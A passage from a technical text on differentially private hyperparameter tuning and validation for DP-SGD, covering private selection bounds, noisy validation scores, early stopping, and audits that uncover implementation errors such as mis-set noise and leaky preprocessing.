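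The original theorem gives a poor bound when δ is above zero, as it is in DP-SGD. For base runs with δ = 10⁻⁶ and a cap of 100 runs, its bound on the total δ exceeds 0.14, which is useless as a guarantee. Liu and Talwar had not tried to optimise the δ term. Papernot and Steinke avoided the problem by working with Rényi DP, which most DP-SGD accountants could already calculate.

Let r(k) be a limit on the Rényi divergence at order k that holds for every candidate setting. With a logarithmic number of runs m, whose average is E[m], the released result has the limit

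r′(k) = r(k) + (1 − 1/j) · r(j) + ln(1/γ)/j + ln E[m]/(k − 1).

Here j is a second order, which the developer can choose to make the bound as small as possible. The term r(k) is the privacy loss of one run. The two terms with j account for what the released result reveals about the discarded runs, and they correspond to the second ε in 2ε. The last term grows only with the logarithm of the average number of runs.

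### A worked example

Suppose each base run satisfies zero-concentrated differential privacy with ρ = 0.1, so that r(k) = 0.1k, and the target is δ = 10⁻⁶. This formula for r(k) is exact for Gaussian noise without sampling. For DP-SGD with random batches, software would instead use the values of r(k) calculated for the run. Mironov's conversion adds ln(10⁶)/(k − 1) = 13.82/(k − 1) to the divergence, and the accountant uses the order k that gives the smallest ε.

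For a single run, the best order is about 12.75, which gives

ε = 1.275 + 1.175 = 2.45.

Ten composed runs have ρ = 1. The best order is then about 4.72, and

ε = 4.72 + 3.72 ≈ 8.43.

For private selection, the average of the logarithmic distribution is (1/γ − 1)/ln(1/γ). It equals 10 at γ ≈ 0.0269, where ln(1/γ) ≈ 3.615. With j = 6, the two middle terms of the theorem are 0.50 and 0.60. With k = 13.7, the first term is 1.37, the last is 2.30/12.7 = 0.18, and the conversion adds 13.82/12.7 = 1.09. The total is

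ε = 1.37 + 1.10 + 0.18 + 1.09 = 3.74.

A search that averages ten runs has about one and a half times the privacy loss of a single run, and less than half the loss under composition. With an average of 100 runs, the privacy loss is 4.32 under selection, compared with 33.5 under composition.

How well a search works depends on how the number of runs is distributed, as well as on its average. With the logarithmic distribution in this example, 27% of searches stop after one run. Papernot and Steinke found this to be a problem in practice, and they also analysed the Poisson distribution, which stays much closer to its average. They measure quality by the share of single runs that the released model beats on average, which is m/(m + 1) for the best of m runs. The table applies their formulas to the same base run. The Poisson figure assumes Gaussian noise.

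| Number of runs | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Share of single runs beaten |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.45 | 50% |
| Logarithmic, average 10 | 3.74 | 75% |
| Poisson, average 10 | 4.1 | 90% |
| Geometric, average 10 | 4.36 | 83% |
| Exactly 10, by composition | 8.43 | 91% |

In this example, the Poisson distribution is better than the geometric one on both counts. It also gave the best tradeoff between accuracy and privacy when Papernot and Steinke tuned the learning rate of an image classifier on MNIST, repeating the search 500 times. A Poisson search can draw zero runs and must then release something unrelated to the data, but with an average of ten runs this happens less than once in 20,000 searches.

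The theorem needs one limit r(k) that covers all the candidates. Candidates that differ only in learning rate or clipping norm share a limit automatically, because neither setting affects the privacy of a run. The sampling rate and the number of steps do affect it, so *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2023) sets the same target ε and δ for every candidate and calculates the noise multiplier each one needs to meet them. Candidates with the same ε and δ can still have different Rényi curves, so the limit at each order is the largest value among all the candidates.

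### Is the threefold cost real?

Xiang and colleagues constructed an example in which the privacy loss from releasing one model out of many is nearly three times the loss from releasing the only model trained. Their base algorithm has three possible results, whose probabilities depend only on whether the dataset has an even or odd number of records. Adding one record therefore switches the algorithm from one set of probabilities to the other.

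| Records | Worst result | Middle result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 89.7% | 0.27% | 10.0% |
| Odd | 72.7% | 0.10% | 27.2% |

No probability differs between the two datasets by more than a factor of e, so a single run has ε = 1. When the number of runs is drawn from a geometric distribution with mean 1,000, the search releases the middle result with probability 0.026% on the even dataset and 0.00134% on the odd one. The ratio is about 19.4, and its natural logarithm is 2.96, just below the theoretical limit of 3.

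The middle result reveals so much because the search releases it only if two things happen. Some run must produce it, which is e times as likely on the even dataset. The search must also stop before any run produces the best result, and each run is e times as likely to produce the best result on the odd dataset. This second difference affects both factors in the denominator of Liu and Talwar's formula, so the combined ratio is close to e³.

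Therefore, no theorem that uses only the base run's ε can improve noticeably on 3ε when the number of runs follows a geometric distribution. A better bound has to use some other property of the base run, and for DP-SGD the trade-off function is one such property.

Xiang and colleagues start from the way selection changes the probability of each model. Let F be the probability that a single run scores lower than a given model. The search multiplies the model's original probability by the weight

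ω(F) = Σ m · Pr[m runs] · F^(m−1),

because any of the m runs could have produced it and all the others must have scored lower. One record can affect the released result in two ways. It can change how often a run produces the model, which the base run's ε limits, and it can change the model's rank F and so its weight. The trade-off function f limits the change in rank. The total cost at a given δ is

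ε_run + max over a of ln( ω(1 − a) / ω(f(a)) ),

where ε_run is the base run's ε at δ/E[m].

Suppose the base run has μ = 1 and the number of runs in the search follows a geometric distribution with mean 100. The largest change in weight occurs for a model in the top 1.6% of runs on one dataset, which must still be in the top 12.6% on the neighbouring dataset, so the second term is 3.3. For a total δ of 10⁻⁵, ε_run is about 5.35, so the search has ε ≈ 8.7. Papernot and Steinke's theorem gives 11.2 with Mironov's conversion.

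If the calculation used only the base run's pair, ε = 4.36 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the second term would be more than twice as large. That pair allows a model in the top 1.3% on one dataset to rank near the bottom on the other. This cannot happen in a run with μ = 1, but a calculation based only on ε and δ has to allow for it.

The next table shows their results for DP-SGD at a sampling rate of 0.1, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The searches averaging 21 runs use the logarithmic distribution, and those averaging 1,000 use the geometric one.

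| ε of one run | Average runs | Limit from Rényi DP | Limit from trade-off function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1.86 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 21 | 6.58 | 5.48 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10.61 | 8.62 |

The new limit lets a developer run a longer search at roughly the same total ε. The average number of runs rose from 21 to 144, which raised test accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points on four image datasets. Even this limit may be loose, since the simulated attacks described earlier fell well short of it. However, Xiang and colleagues do not know which scoring rule would help an attacker most, so a stronger attack could come closer to the limit.

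These figures use the central-limit approximation for DP-SGD, which can understate ε. The formula works with any valid trade-off function, so a developer can avoid understating ε by using the numerically calculated μ of Gomez and colleagues instead.

### The price of a reliable search

Private selection adds little privacy loss, but it needs far more runs than an ordinary search to make failure very unlikely. Suppose a single run has an even chance of giving an acceptable model. Without privacy, 20 runs reduce the chance of finding no acceptable model to about one in a million. A private search that draws its number of runs from a geometric distribution may stop after only a few, so it needs about a million runs on average to be as reliable.

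*Privacy-Computation Trade-Offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection* (Talwar, 2025) proves that no general method can avoid the trade-off between privacy and computation. If the search's total ε is at most a constant multiple of the base run's ε, the number of runs must grow as a power of 1/β, where β is the chance that the search fails. Without a privacy requirement, the number of runs only has to grow with the logarithm of 1/β.

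The proof uses two datasets that differ in many records. On the first, the base algorithm almost always gives a bad result, and good ones are so rare that the search will probably never find one, so it must release a bad result fairly often. On the second, the base algorithm almost always gives a good result, so a reliable search should hardly ever release a bad one. But because the search is private, its probability of releasing a bad result can change by only a limited factor with each record that differs. It must therefore still release a bad result on the second dataset with some minimum probability. A developer can lower that minimum only by allowing more runs or a larger ε.

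Talwar also describes a compromise that nearly matches this limit. The developer runs several independent searches of Liu and Talwar's kind and releases the best result. The privacy losses of the searches compose, but each search can fail much more often than the whole procedure. For a failure rate of one in a million, the options are roughly as follows.

| Method | Average runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
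| Exactly 20 runs | 20 | 20ε |
| Best of three random searches | 300 | 9ε |
| Best of two random searches | 2,000 | 6ε |
| One random search | 1,000,000 | 3ε |

Hyperparameter tuning can usually tolerate a higher failure rate, since failure means releasing a mediocre model, not breaking the privacy guarantee. Even so, the increase in the number of runs is noticeable at ordinary failure rates. An ordinary random search needs 45 runs for a 90% chance of finding a model in the top 5% of runs, while a search that draws its number of runs from a geometric distribution achieves this with an average of 200. The lower bound also applies to the worst possible base algorithm, and Talwar leaves open whether reasonable assumptions about real training would allow a more efficient search.

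According to Talwar, Israel's Ministry of Health used Liu and Talwar's algorithm to release data on live births from 2014. Each trial in such a project can involve training a generative model, so extra runs add a lot of computation.

### Tuning on a sample of the data

Koskela and Kulkarni reduce both the privacy loss and the computation by tuning on a small random subset of the private data. They add each record to the tuning set with a probability such as 0.1, run private selection on that set, and then train the final model with the chosen settings. The final model is trained on either all the records or only those left out of the tuning set.

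Sampling amplifies the privacy of the search, just as it does for a training step. If the final run uses only the remaining records, no record is used in both the search and the final run. Koskela and Kulkarni derived a separate Rényi bound for this case. It is usually, but not always, the tighter of the two, which suggests that their proof could be improved.

The best settings for a tenth of the data may not suit all of it. Koskela and Kulkarni keep the clipping norm, noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps the same and raise the learning rate in proportion to the size of the dataset. Over T steps, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of

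ησC√T / L.

If the dataset grows tenfold and the sampling rate stays the same, the batch size L also grows tenfold, so raising the learning rate tenfold leaves the total noise unchanged. This linear scaling rule is a heuristic, and it did not work for Adam, which gave better results with the learning rate unchanged.

With 15 runs on average and a tenth of the data, the search and the final run together process 15 × 0.1 + 1 = 2.5 datasets' worth of examples per epoch, compared with 15 for ordinary private selection. This is a sixfold reduction, or about eightfold with 45 runs. In tests on three image datasets and a set of film reviews, the method gave better accuracy for the same total ε than Papernot and Steinke's search on the full data. The models were small, and the CIFAR-10 test trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. For both methods, the comparison treated the test data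 used for scoring as public.

### Adaptive search

Private selection picks each setting without looking at the earlier results. Many ordinary tuning programs use those results to choose the next setting, for example by trying a lower learning rate after a high one makes training unstable. Papernot and Steinke warn that their theorem does not cover this kind of search.

Composition covers adaptive tuning, since it allows each private run to depend on the results of earlier runs. According to Koskela and Kulkarni, Shubhankar Mohapatra and colleagues found that plain Rényi composition often gave a smaller ε than Liu and Talwar's method for a moderate number of adaptive trials. The worked example shows how this can happen, since seven composed runs give an ε of 6.92, less than three times the 2.45 for a single run.

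The later limits have removed most of this advantage. In the same example, the privacy loss is 3.74 for private selection with an average of ten runs, compared with 3.52 for composition over two runs and 4.37 over three. Composition still lets the developer see every score, stop whenever the privacy budget runs out, and publish all the models. An adaptive search is therefore worth considering if it can find good settings in two or three trials.

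### Guarantees fixed after the result

All these methods fix ε and look for the most accurate model. A developer may instead need a certain accuracy and want the smallest ε that can achieve it. The obvious approach is to double ε from 1 until a model is accurate enough. If the task needs an ε of 4.1, the runs at 1, 2, 4 and 8 use a total ε of 15. In the worst case, the total is four times the necessary ε.

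Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, developed a search over candidates with different values of ε. If the released model comes from a candidate with ε = 2, the guarantee for that result is roughly 4, even if the search also ran a candidate with ε = 8 and rejected its model. An ex-post guarantee of this kind has the usual form, but its ε depends on the result o:

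Pr[M(D) = o] ≤ e^(ε(o)) · Pr[M(D′) = o].

A simpler method that inspired the search helps to explain why rejected candidates can add no privacy loss. The method adds noise to a series of counts and reports the first one above a noisy threshold. Suppose one record changes each count by at most 1. If the threshold's noise is higher by 1 on the neighbouring dataset, all the counts that fell short before still fall short with the same noise. Only the reported count needs different noise to reach the higher threshold. The privacy loss therefore comes from the threshold and the reported count, however many other counts the method rejects.

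The Rényi version of the search works with DP-SGD, whereas earlier ex-post methods were mostly limited to simple Laplace or Gaussian noise. It also outperformed those methods on linear regression.

The weakness is that, until the search ends, the developer can promise people whose records are in the data only the guarantee for the largest ε on the list. An organisation with a fixed total privacy budget can still use the method by subtracting the actual privacy loss of each search and stopping when too little of the budget remains.

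### Public data and smaller models

Tuning on public data uses none of the privacy budget, but it may lower accuracy. Talwar notes that public substitutes are often poor for tuning. For example, the best clipping norm depends on gradient lengths, which may differ between web photographs and medical scans.

A developer can also tune a smaller version of a large model and transfer the settings. In ordinary training, the established method of maximal update parametrization adjusts each layer's learning rate to its width so that the best base learning rate stays about the same when the network grows. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* explains why this fails with DP-SGD, where the noise in a layer grows with its width but the clipped signal does not. Making all layers four times as wide roughly halves the signal's share of each update. Changing the learning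 rate cannot correct this because that scales signal and noise equally.

The paper remedies this by adding more noise to the small model, so that each layer has the same signal-to-noise ratio as in the large one. It also adjusts each layer's share of the clipping norm. In one CIFAR-10 example, the large network has layers of 8,192 units and a noise multiplier of about 1.02. The small network has layers of 128 units and needs a noise multiplier of 6.91.

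This extra noise also keeps the privacy loss from the trial runs small. With batches of 500 and 1,000 steps, the central-limit formula gives μ ≈ 0.40 for the large model and 0.046 for each trial. Composing twenty trials gives μ ≈ 0.21, and including the final run brings the total to √(0.40² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.45. The formula slightly underestimates the privacy loss here, but the search clearly adds little. In its experiments, the paper reports ε = 2 for the final model alone, leaving out the search.

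Tuning on a version of GPT-2 with 76 million parameters instead of 788 million reduced the theoretical computation by 90%, though the time for each run fell only from about 30 minutes to 11. With this method, the best learning rate for simple networks on CIFAR-10 changed by a factor of about 1.6 between widths of 256 and 8,192, compared with 5.7 under the standard approach. The method works across widths and batch sizes, but not across numbers of layers. It also assumes that noise dominates the updates, which may not hold for runs with very large batches, such as private pretraining.

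### Choosing a method

The table compares the main options. ε stands for the cost of one base run.

| Method | Privacy cost of tuning | Computing cost | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | None | Trials without private noise are possible | Public data resemble the private data |
| Composition | Grows with every trial | All trials at full size | Only a few trials |
| Private selection | Total of about 1.5ε to 3ε in most cases | All trials at full size, in a random number | Settings drawn at random, other results kept secret |
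| Selection on a sample | Lower than selection on all the data | About a sixth, for 15 trials | The learning rate scales with the data |
| Ex-post selection | Total of about twice the released run's ε | Possibly several runs per candidate | No fixed ε promised beforehand |
| Transfer from a small model | Small if the trials are much noisier | About a tenth per trial, in theory | Same number of layers, updates mostly noise |

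The simplest way to limit privacy loss is to tune less on the private data. A developer can start with public data or settings known to work on similar tasks, then use private records only to tune the settings that remain uncertain, often just the learning rate. If two trials are enough, composition is a simple way to account for their total privacy loss, and it allows the second trial to depend on the result of the first.

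Private selection is the better default for a longer search. Drawing the number of runs from a Poisson distribution suits a modest search, and the trade-off function gives the tightest limit on privacy loss for DP-SGD. If the dataset is large and training uses plain DP-SGD, searching on a tenth of the records reduces both privacy loss and computation. If the model is too expensive to train repeatedly, a developer can search on a narrower version and count those trials in the total privacy loss. Ex-post selection is suitable only if the accuracy requirement is firm and the people protected would accept the largest ε on the list.

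With any method, the developer must fix the candidate list, the distribution of the number of runs and the total budget before the first private run. Changing any of them in response to a result makes the search adaptive, and the limits for private selection no longer apply.

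## Protecting validation and test data

The ε from a DP-SGD accountant covers only the records used to compute gradients. Developers usually score their models on separate validation records and use the scores to decide when to stop training, which checkpoint to keep and which model to release. These records therefore influence the released model too, but the accountant's ε does not limit that influence.

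If a developer chooses a hyperparameter by its validation score, an attacker might work out its value from the released classifier and then learn something about the validation records. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate pointed this out in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2011), five years before Abadi and colleagues trained deep networks with DP-SGD.

*Differentially Private Bayesian Optimization* (Kusner, Gardner and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a hospital that publishes updated hyperparameters just after admitting a prominent public figure. If one hyperparameter correlates strongly with a disease the patient may have, an attacker could link a change in it to the patient.

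### Whose costs to add up

Suppose training has ε = 2 for the training records and scoring has ε = 1 for the validation records. If nobody is in both sets, the two values do not add. Training records affect the scores only through models that are already private, so scoring is post-processing for the people in the training set, and their ε stays at 2. Validation records affect only the scores and the choices that follow from them, so ε is 1 for the people in the validation set. A developer who wants a single number for everyone can report the larger value.

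If the same person is in both sets, the two ε values add under simple composition, giving that person a total of ε = 3. An accountant that tracks the whole privacy loss gives a smaller total. For example, μ = 0.5 for training and μ = 0.2 for scoring combine to μ ≈ 0.54.

Public validation data add no privacy loss. The overall guarantee is then the guarantee for the training records, which includes the privacy loss from choosing among several private runs. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend this option when a small public dataset from the same distribution is available.

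A split can easily put the same person in both sets. If a hospital assigns individual scans at random, a patient with 50 scans will almost certainly have some in each set, so the hospital should assign whole patients. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (Räisä, Koskela and Honkela, 2026) also requires a split in which neighbouring datasets differ in only one part. Under add-or-remove adjacency, cutting a file after the first 80% of the records violates this requirement, because removing an early record can move a later one across the boundary. Assigning each patient by an independent random draw satisfies it.

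### Separate training parts and a randomised choice

Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed a procedure for private validation data that works with any ε-differentially private training method. The developer lists m settings without looking at the data and then proceeds as follows.

1. Divide the records into m + 1 equal parts.
2. Train one candidate on each of the first m parts, with a different setting each time.
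3. Count the mistakes zᵢ that each candidate i makes on the last part.
4. Release candidate i with probability proportional to e^(−εzᵢ/2).

At ε = 1, a candidate with 510 mistakes is about 150 times less likely to be chosen than one with 500, but a candidate with 502 is only 2.7 times less likely. The rule can therefore pick a slightly worse model, and this randomness hides the effect of any one validation record. With probability 1 − β, the model chosen from m candidates makes at most 2 ln(m/β)/ε more mistakes than the best one. For ten candidates, ε = 1 and β = 5%, that is about 11 mistakes, or 0.1 percentage points if the last part has 10,000 records.

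The whole procedure is ε-differentially private, however many candidates there are, because each person is in only one part and so can affect either one candidate or the final choice, but not both. The developer could publish all the candidates under the same guarantee.

The drawback is that this method needs a lot of data, as Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge. With ten candidates, each trains on an eleventh of the records. In DP-SGD with the same sampling rate and noise multiplier, the batches would also be an eleventh of the size, so the noise in the averaged gradient would be 11 times as large. Private selection with a random number of runs avoids this by training every candidate on all the training records, but the validation scores then need separate privacy protection.

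### Adding noise to the score

Liu and Talwar protect validation records by adding noise to each model's score before the search compares the scores. For a fixed model, one validation record changes the number of correct answers by at most 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε₂ makes the count ε₂-differentially private. If each training run is ε₁-differentially private and the number of runs is drawn from a geometric distribution, the whole search is 3ε₁-differentially private for training records and 3ε₂-differentially private for validation records. For a person in both sets, the privacy parameter is 3(ε₁ + ε₂).

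The privacy loss for the validation group can be small, even with little noise. With 10,000 validation records and ε₂ = 0.1, the noise added to the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 14, or 0.14 percentage points of accuracy, and the whole search has a privacy loss of ε = 0.3 for the validation group.

A developer who wants to see every score needs composition instead. Suppose the developer scores 100 models on 10,000 records and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50 to each count, which is half a percentage point of accuracy. The sensitivity is 1, so each score has a Rényi divergence of at most k/(2 × 50²) = 0.0002k at order k. For 100 scores the limit is 0.02k. With Mironov's conversion at δ = 10⁻⁵ and k = 25, this gives

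ε = 0.02 × 25 + ln(10⁵)/24 = 0.50 + 0.48 ≈ 0.98.

For the same noise, the tighter conversion lowers this to 0.79, and an exact calculation gives 0.73. Liu and Talwar's search needs noise with a standard deviation of only about 4 correct answers for a total of ε = 1, but the developer sees just the winner and its noisy score.

The winning model's score is also too high. If all 100 models are equally good, noise alone raises the highest score by about 1.25 points on average. Scoring the winner again with fresh noise removes this part of the error and adds almost no privacy loss.

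Kusner and colleagues protect an adaptive search by adding privacy noise only to the final setting and the best score. The search itself uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the unprotected scores so far to choose the next setting. Their main proof limits how much one record can change the outcome by assuming that the scores follow a Gaussian process, a random model of how scores vary between settings and datasets. They also give versions with other smoothness assumptions. Noisy counts give a more dependable guarantee because they need no such assumptions.

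### The calculation from 2016

Abadi and colleagues worked out a validation cost in the appendix of their 2016 paper. They took a target accuracy of 95% on 10,000 validation records and accepted a loss of at most 100 correct answers, or one percentage point. A theorem by Anupam Gupta and colleagues on repeating a private algorithm then gives the condition

100 > 8 ln(40/p),

where p is the chance that a randomly chosen setting reaches the target. The 40 comes from allowing a 5% chance of failure. If one setting out of K reaches the target, p is 1/K, and the condition holds for K up to about 6,700. Abadi and colleagues concluded that a developer could try 6,700 settings at ε = 4 for the validation set. They had tried no more than a hundred in their own experiments.

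The calculation applies to the theorem's procedure, which needs (40/p)² · ln(40/p) training runs. That is about 900 billion runs for 6,700 settings and more than 100 million for a hundred. The result shows that a large search need not weaken the validation group's privacy much, but it does not cover an ordinary search that trains each setting once and compares exact scores. Liu and Talwar's later methods made such a guarantee practical by reducing the number of runs to roughly the number of settings.

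### Early stopping, checkpoints and test scores

Early stopping ends training when the validation score reaches a target or stops improving. Each check uses the validation records again, even if the developer trains only one model. Checking accuracy after each of 100 epochs causes the same privacy loss as scoring 100 models, so noise of 50 correct answers again gives ε ≈ 1 for the validation group. Many programs monitor the average loss instead of accuracy. One badly predicted record can have a very large loss, so the program must cap each record's loss before adding noise, much as DP-SGD clips gradients.

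A developer who stops once accuracy passes a fixed target can use the sparse vector technique, the noisy-threshold method behind the ex-post search. At ε = 1, it needs Laplace noise of scale 2 on the threshold and scale 4 on each count, however many checks fall short. These scales are much smaller than 50 because the developer learns only when the target was reached.

If training stops early, the ε calculated for the maximum number of steps still holds for the training group, since publishing fewer models cannot reveal more. The lower ε calculated from the steps actually taken is only an ex-post guarantee, because the number of steps depends on the data.

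Räisä and colleagues developed a method in which the developer trains with a small privacy budget, checks the model's accuracy on separate private validation data through a noisy test, and uses more budget only if the model falls short. The total privacy loss is the larger of the summed training losses up to that point and the loss from the stopping rule. In their main experiment, they generated artificial census records and required a classifier trained on them to reach a minimum accuracy. The stopping rule's Rényi privacy loss was 0.01, no more than the smallest training budget they tried, so it added nothing to the total. Adding Gaussian noise to each accuracy measurement generally led to more accurate models, while the sparse vector technique stopped at smaller values of ε.

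Choosing among the checkpoints of one run uses less of the privacy budget than choosing among separate runs. The DP-SGD guarantee already covers all the checkpoints, so choosing one adds no privacy loss for people in the training data if none of them are also in the validation data. For people in the validation data, choosing with the randomised rule of Chaudhuri and colleagues adds a privacy loss of ε, regardless of the number of checkpoints. With 50 checkpoints and ε = 1, there is a 95% probability that the chosen checkpoint gets at most 14 fewer validation examples right than the best one.

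Publishing a test score reveals further information about the test data, even if the score influences no decision. Suppose an attacker has the model and knows every test record except possibly Alice's. The attacker can count the correct answers on the known records, and if the exact published count is one higher, Alice was in the test set. Publishing an exact count therefore satisfies no differential privacy guarantee with finite ε and δ below 1. Rounding the score usually hides the difference, but not when the count is next to a rounding boundary. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 correct answers, or 0.1 percentage points on 10,000 records, gives an ε below 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The same noise distorts scores for small groups more, since it amounts to 20 percentage points for a group of 50 people.

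### Paying for validation inside training

Some methods include validation in every training step. *DPSUR* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) takes an ordinary DP-SGD step, then compares the new model's loss with the old one's on a fresh random batch. It accepts the step only if the loss seems to have fallen.

The test compares the loss on private records before and after each training step, so it clips the change in loss to a small range, from −C to C, and adds noise. It accepts the step if the noisy change is below a threshold. Almost every change is larger than C in magnitude, so clipping preserves only its sign, but the small range also allows the noise to be small. With a validation noise multiplier of 1 and a threshold of zero, the test accepts 69% of the steps that reduce the loss and 31% of those that increase it. A threshold of −C lowers these rates to 50% and 16%, so the test rejects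 more good steps, but a larger share of the steps it accepts are good.

The validation batches come from the training set, so the privacy accounting must combine the losses that training and validation cause for the same people. Rejected steps also use private records, so the guarantee must cover what a rejection reveals. Fu and colleagues report that their method converges faster and is more accurate than DP-SGD on three image datasets and a set of film reviews.

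### Do validation records leak in practice?

There is little direct evidence. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, tested whether an attacker could recognise validation records while studying a defence for training records. Their defence penalises a model if its outputs on training records differ from its outputs on validation records. They ran several known attacks on an even mix of validation records and unused test records. The table shows by how many percentage points the best attack exceeded the 50% accuracy of random guessing.

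| Dataset | Training records, no defence | Training records, with defence | Validation records, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.0 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.4 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| Purchases | 14.2 | 8.9 | 0.7 |
| Hospital stays | 19.1 | 11.0 | 0.3 |

Li, Li and Ribeiro conclude that these attacks pose no threat to validation records. This is plausible because training did not adjust the parameters to improve predictions on those records, and the attacks mostly rely on unusually confident correct predictions.

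However, these models did not use DP-SGD, and the validation records influenced them through a penalty during training, not through a choice between models or a stopping time. Average accuracy can also hide an attack that identifies a few people with near certainty. The attacker could not choose the other records or see several models from the same search. These results would not protect the hospital in Kusner and colleagues' example, because its attacker reads the published settings and doesn't need to query the model.

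### Noise also protects the score from overfitting

A developer who uses the same validation set many times can end up with a model that suits those records and does worse on new ones. Liu and Talwar describe preventing this as another use of differential privacy. If no single record has much effect on the validation results, the developer cannot learn enough about the sample to fit its quirks.

As an extreme example, suppose 10,000 validation records have labels decided by coin flips, so no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50%. A developer scores 1,000 random classifiers on these records, reverses the answers of those below 50%, and combines them all by majority vote. The individual classifiers now average only about 50.4% on the validation set, but the vote scores about 60%. On new records, the vote still scores 50%.

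To keep ε near 1 over 1,000 scores, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 158 correct answers. The developer then often reverses the wrong classifiers, and the vote reaches only about 53% on the validation set. For a fixed total ε, the noise must grow with the number of scores, and the false gain never rises much above three points, however many classifiers the developer tries.

According to Liu and Talwar, earlier work proved a general benefit of private answers for statistics that one record can barely change, such as counts. For a given accuracy, the number of records needed to answer a series of adaptive questions grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, instead of in proportion to it. Both the privacy guarantee and the protection against overfitting depend on the developer seeing only noisy scores, so a training log that also records the exact validation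 accuracy after each epoch removes both.

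## Implementation errors and how audits find them

Every guarantee described so far assumes that the program implements the algorithm in the proof. Errors are hard to notice because training with too little noise still runs normally and usually produces a more accurate model than training with the correct amount. Ordinary tests compare a program's output with a known correct answer, but DP-SGD's output is random, so there is no single correct answer.

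### Wrong clipping and wrong noise

Some implementations get the sensitivity wrong, for example by clipping the average gradient of a batch or leaving batch normalization in the network, so one record can change the sum by more than C. A developer can look for such errors by fixing the parameters and the batch, computing the sum before noise with and without one example, and measuring the difference. If the length of the difference ever exceeds C, the privacy guarantee does not hold.

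To test the noise separately, the developer can set all the gradients to zero, run one step and measure the standard deviation of the result, which should be σC before the division by L. With a million parameters, a single step provides a million draws, enough to measure the standard deviation to within about 0.1%.

A case from 2022 shows what can happen without such tests. Timothy Stevens and colleagues had published backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD, with its code. The gradient of a layer's weights is a product of the layer's input and the error signal passed back from later layers. Their method limits the input to length C₁ and the error signal to length C₂, so one example's gradient for that layer is at most C₁C₂ long. With C₁ = 1, C₂ = 0.01 and batches of 4,096, the program reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST at a stated ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵. Abadi and colleagues had reached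 97% at ε = 8.

Tramèr and colleagues audited the program. For the canary, they took an image from the MNIST test set, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They tried 25 images, training 1,000 models for each, and kept the easiest one to detect. They then trained another 2,000 models to choose a loss threshold, and discarded all these models before the real test.

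For the test, the auditors trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it. The loss on the canary was below the threshold in 4,922 of the models trained with it and in 174 of the others. Confidence limits that fail less than once in ten billion audits put the true positive rate at 4.49% or more and the false positive rate at 0.27% or less. The ratio of these rates gives ε > 2.79, more than 13 times the stated value of 0.21, which would allow a true positive rate only about 1.23 times the false positive rate.

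The error was in the sensitivity. The program averaged the loss over the batch, so each example's error signal was already divided by 4,096 when the program clipped it to C₂. Each example could still contribute up to C₁C₂ after clipping, but the program set the noise as if averaging had reduced this limit to C₁C₂/4,096, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. Stevens and colleagues acknowledged the error and began correcting the noise. Tramèr and colleagues found that the correct amount made the model much less accurate, and they also knew of two similar mistakes in earlier projects.

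The audit proved that the program was wrong, but its lower bound of 2.79 is far below the worst-case privacy loss from noise 4,096 times too small. A smaller audit of 1,000 models, taking about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have refuted the claim with 99% confidence. A check needing even less computation would also have worked. If one example can change the batch gradient by at most s, the gradient of a batch of B examples can be no longer than B · s, and the original program violated this limit.

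### Preprocessing that uses the private data

A tokenizer splits text into the units that a language model reads. Developers often build its vocabulary from the most common strings of characters in a body of text. If they use the private text, they publish an exact statistic of it with the model. Suppose a rare surname makes the cutoff only because Alice's messages repeat it. Its presence in the vocabulary then reveals that her messages were in the data, and noise added in the later training steps cannot hide that.

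The same problem affects any setting that a program reads from the records. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) reports two examples in software for tabular data. The logistic regression in Diffprivlib, a general privacy library, takes its list of classes from the training labels, so one patient with a rare diagnosis can add a class to the published model. Another library, dpmm, sets each column's range from its largest value, so a single extreme record changes the range.

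An audit that measures only the model's loss on a canary can miss these leaks. Comparing the vocabulary, class list or column ranges from two neighbouring datasets reveals them. Developers can fix the leaks by taking these settings from public data or from the user, or by estimating them with noise and counting the resulting privacy loss towards the total.

### Predictable noise and rounded noise

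Computers usually produce random numbers by applying a fixed calculation to a starting value, the seed. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the noise and subtract it. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all if they can recognise the right one. The privacy proof assumes that nobody can predict the noise, so the program needs a cryptographic random number generator with a long, secret seed.

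Rounding causes a different leak, because a computer can store only certain numbers. Suppose a program's noise is always a multiple of 0.01, and the true sum is 3 without Alice's record and 3.005 with it. An output of 3.125 is then possible only with her record. In real programs the gaps between numbers are much smaller, so the differences appear only in the last digits. An attacker needs the exact noisy sum to exploit them, so the leak is harder to use against a finished model than against a published statistic. One remedy is to round the sum to a grid, add noise drawn from the same grid, and use a privacy proof that covers this discrete noise.

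Audits based on canary losses are poor at finding predictable noise or rounding differences. The noise has the right distribution across many runs with fresh seeds, and the rounding differences are far too small to affect the loss noticeably. Developers have to find these errors by reading the code.

### Replaying a program on two datasets

The attacks described so far test training without inspecting the program's internal steps. Cebere and colleagues developed a test that examines the points where the program adds noise.

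1. Run the program on a small dataset, and record every input to a noise-adding function, its stated sensitivity, its output and the state of the random number generator.
2. Run the program again on a neighbouring dataset, but make each of these functions return its recorded output.
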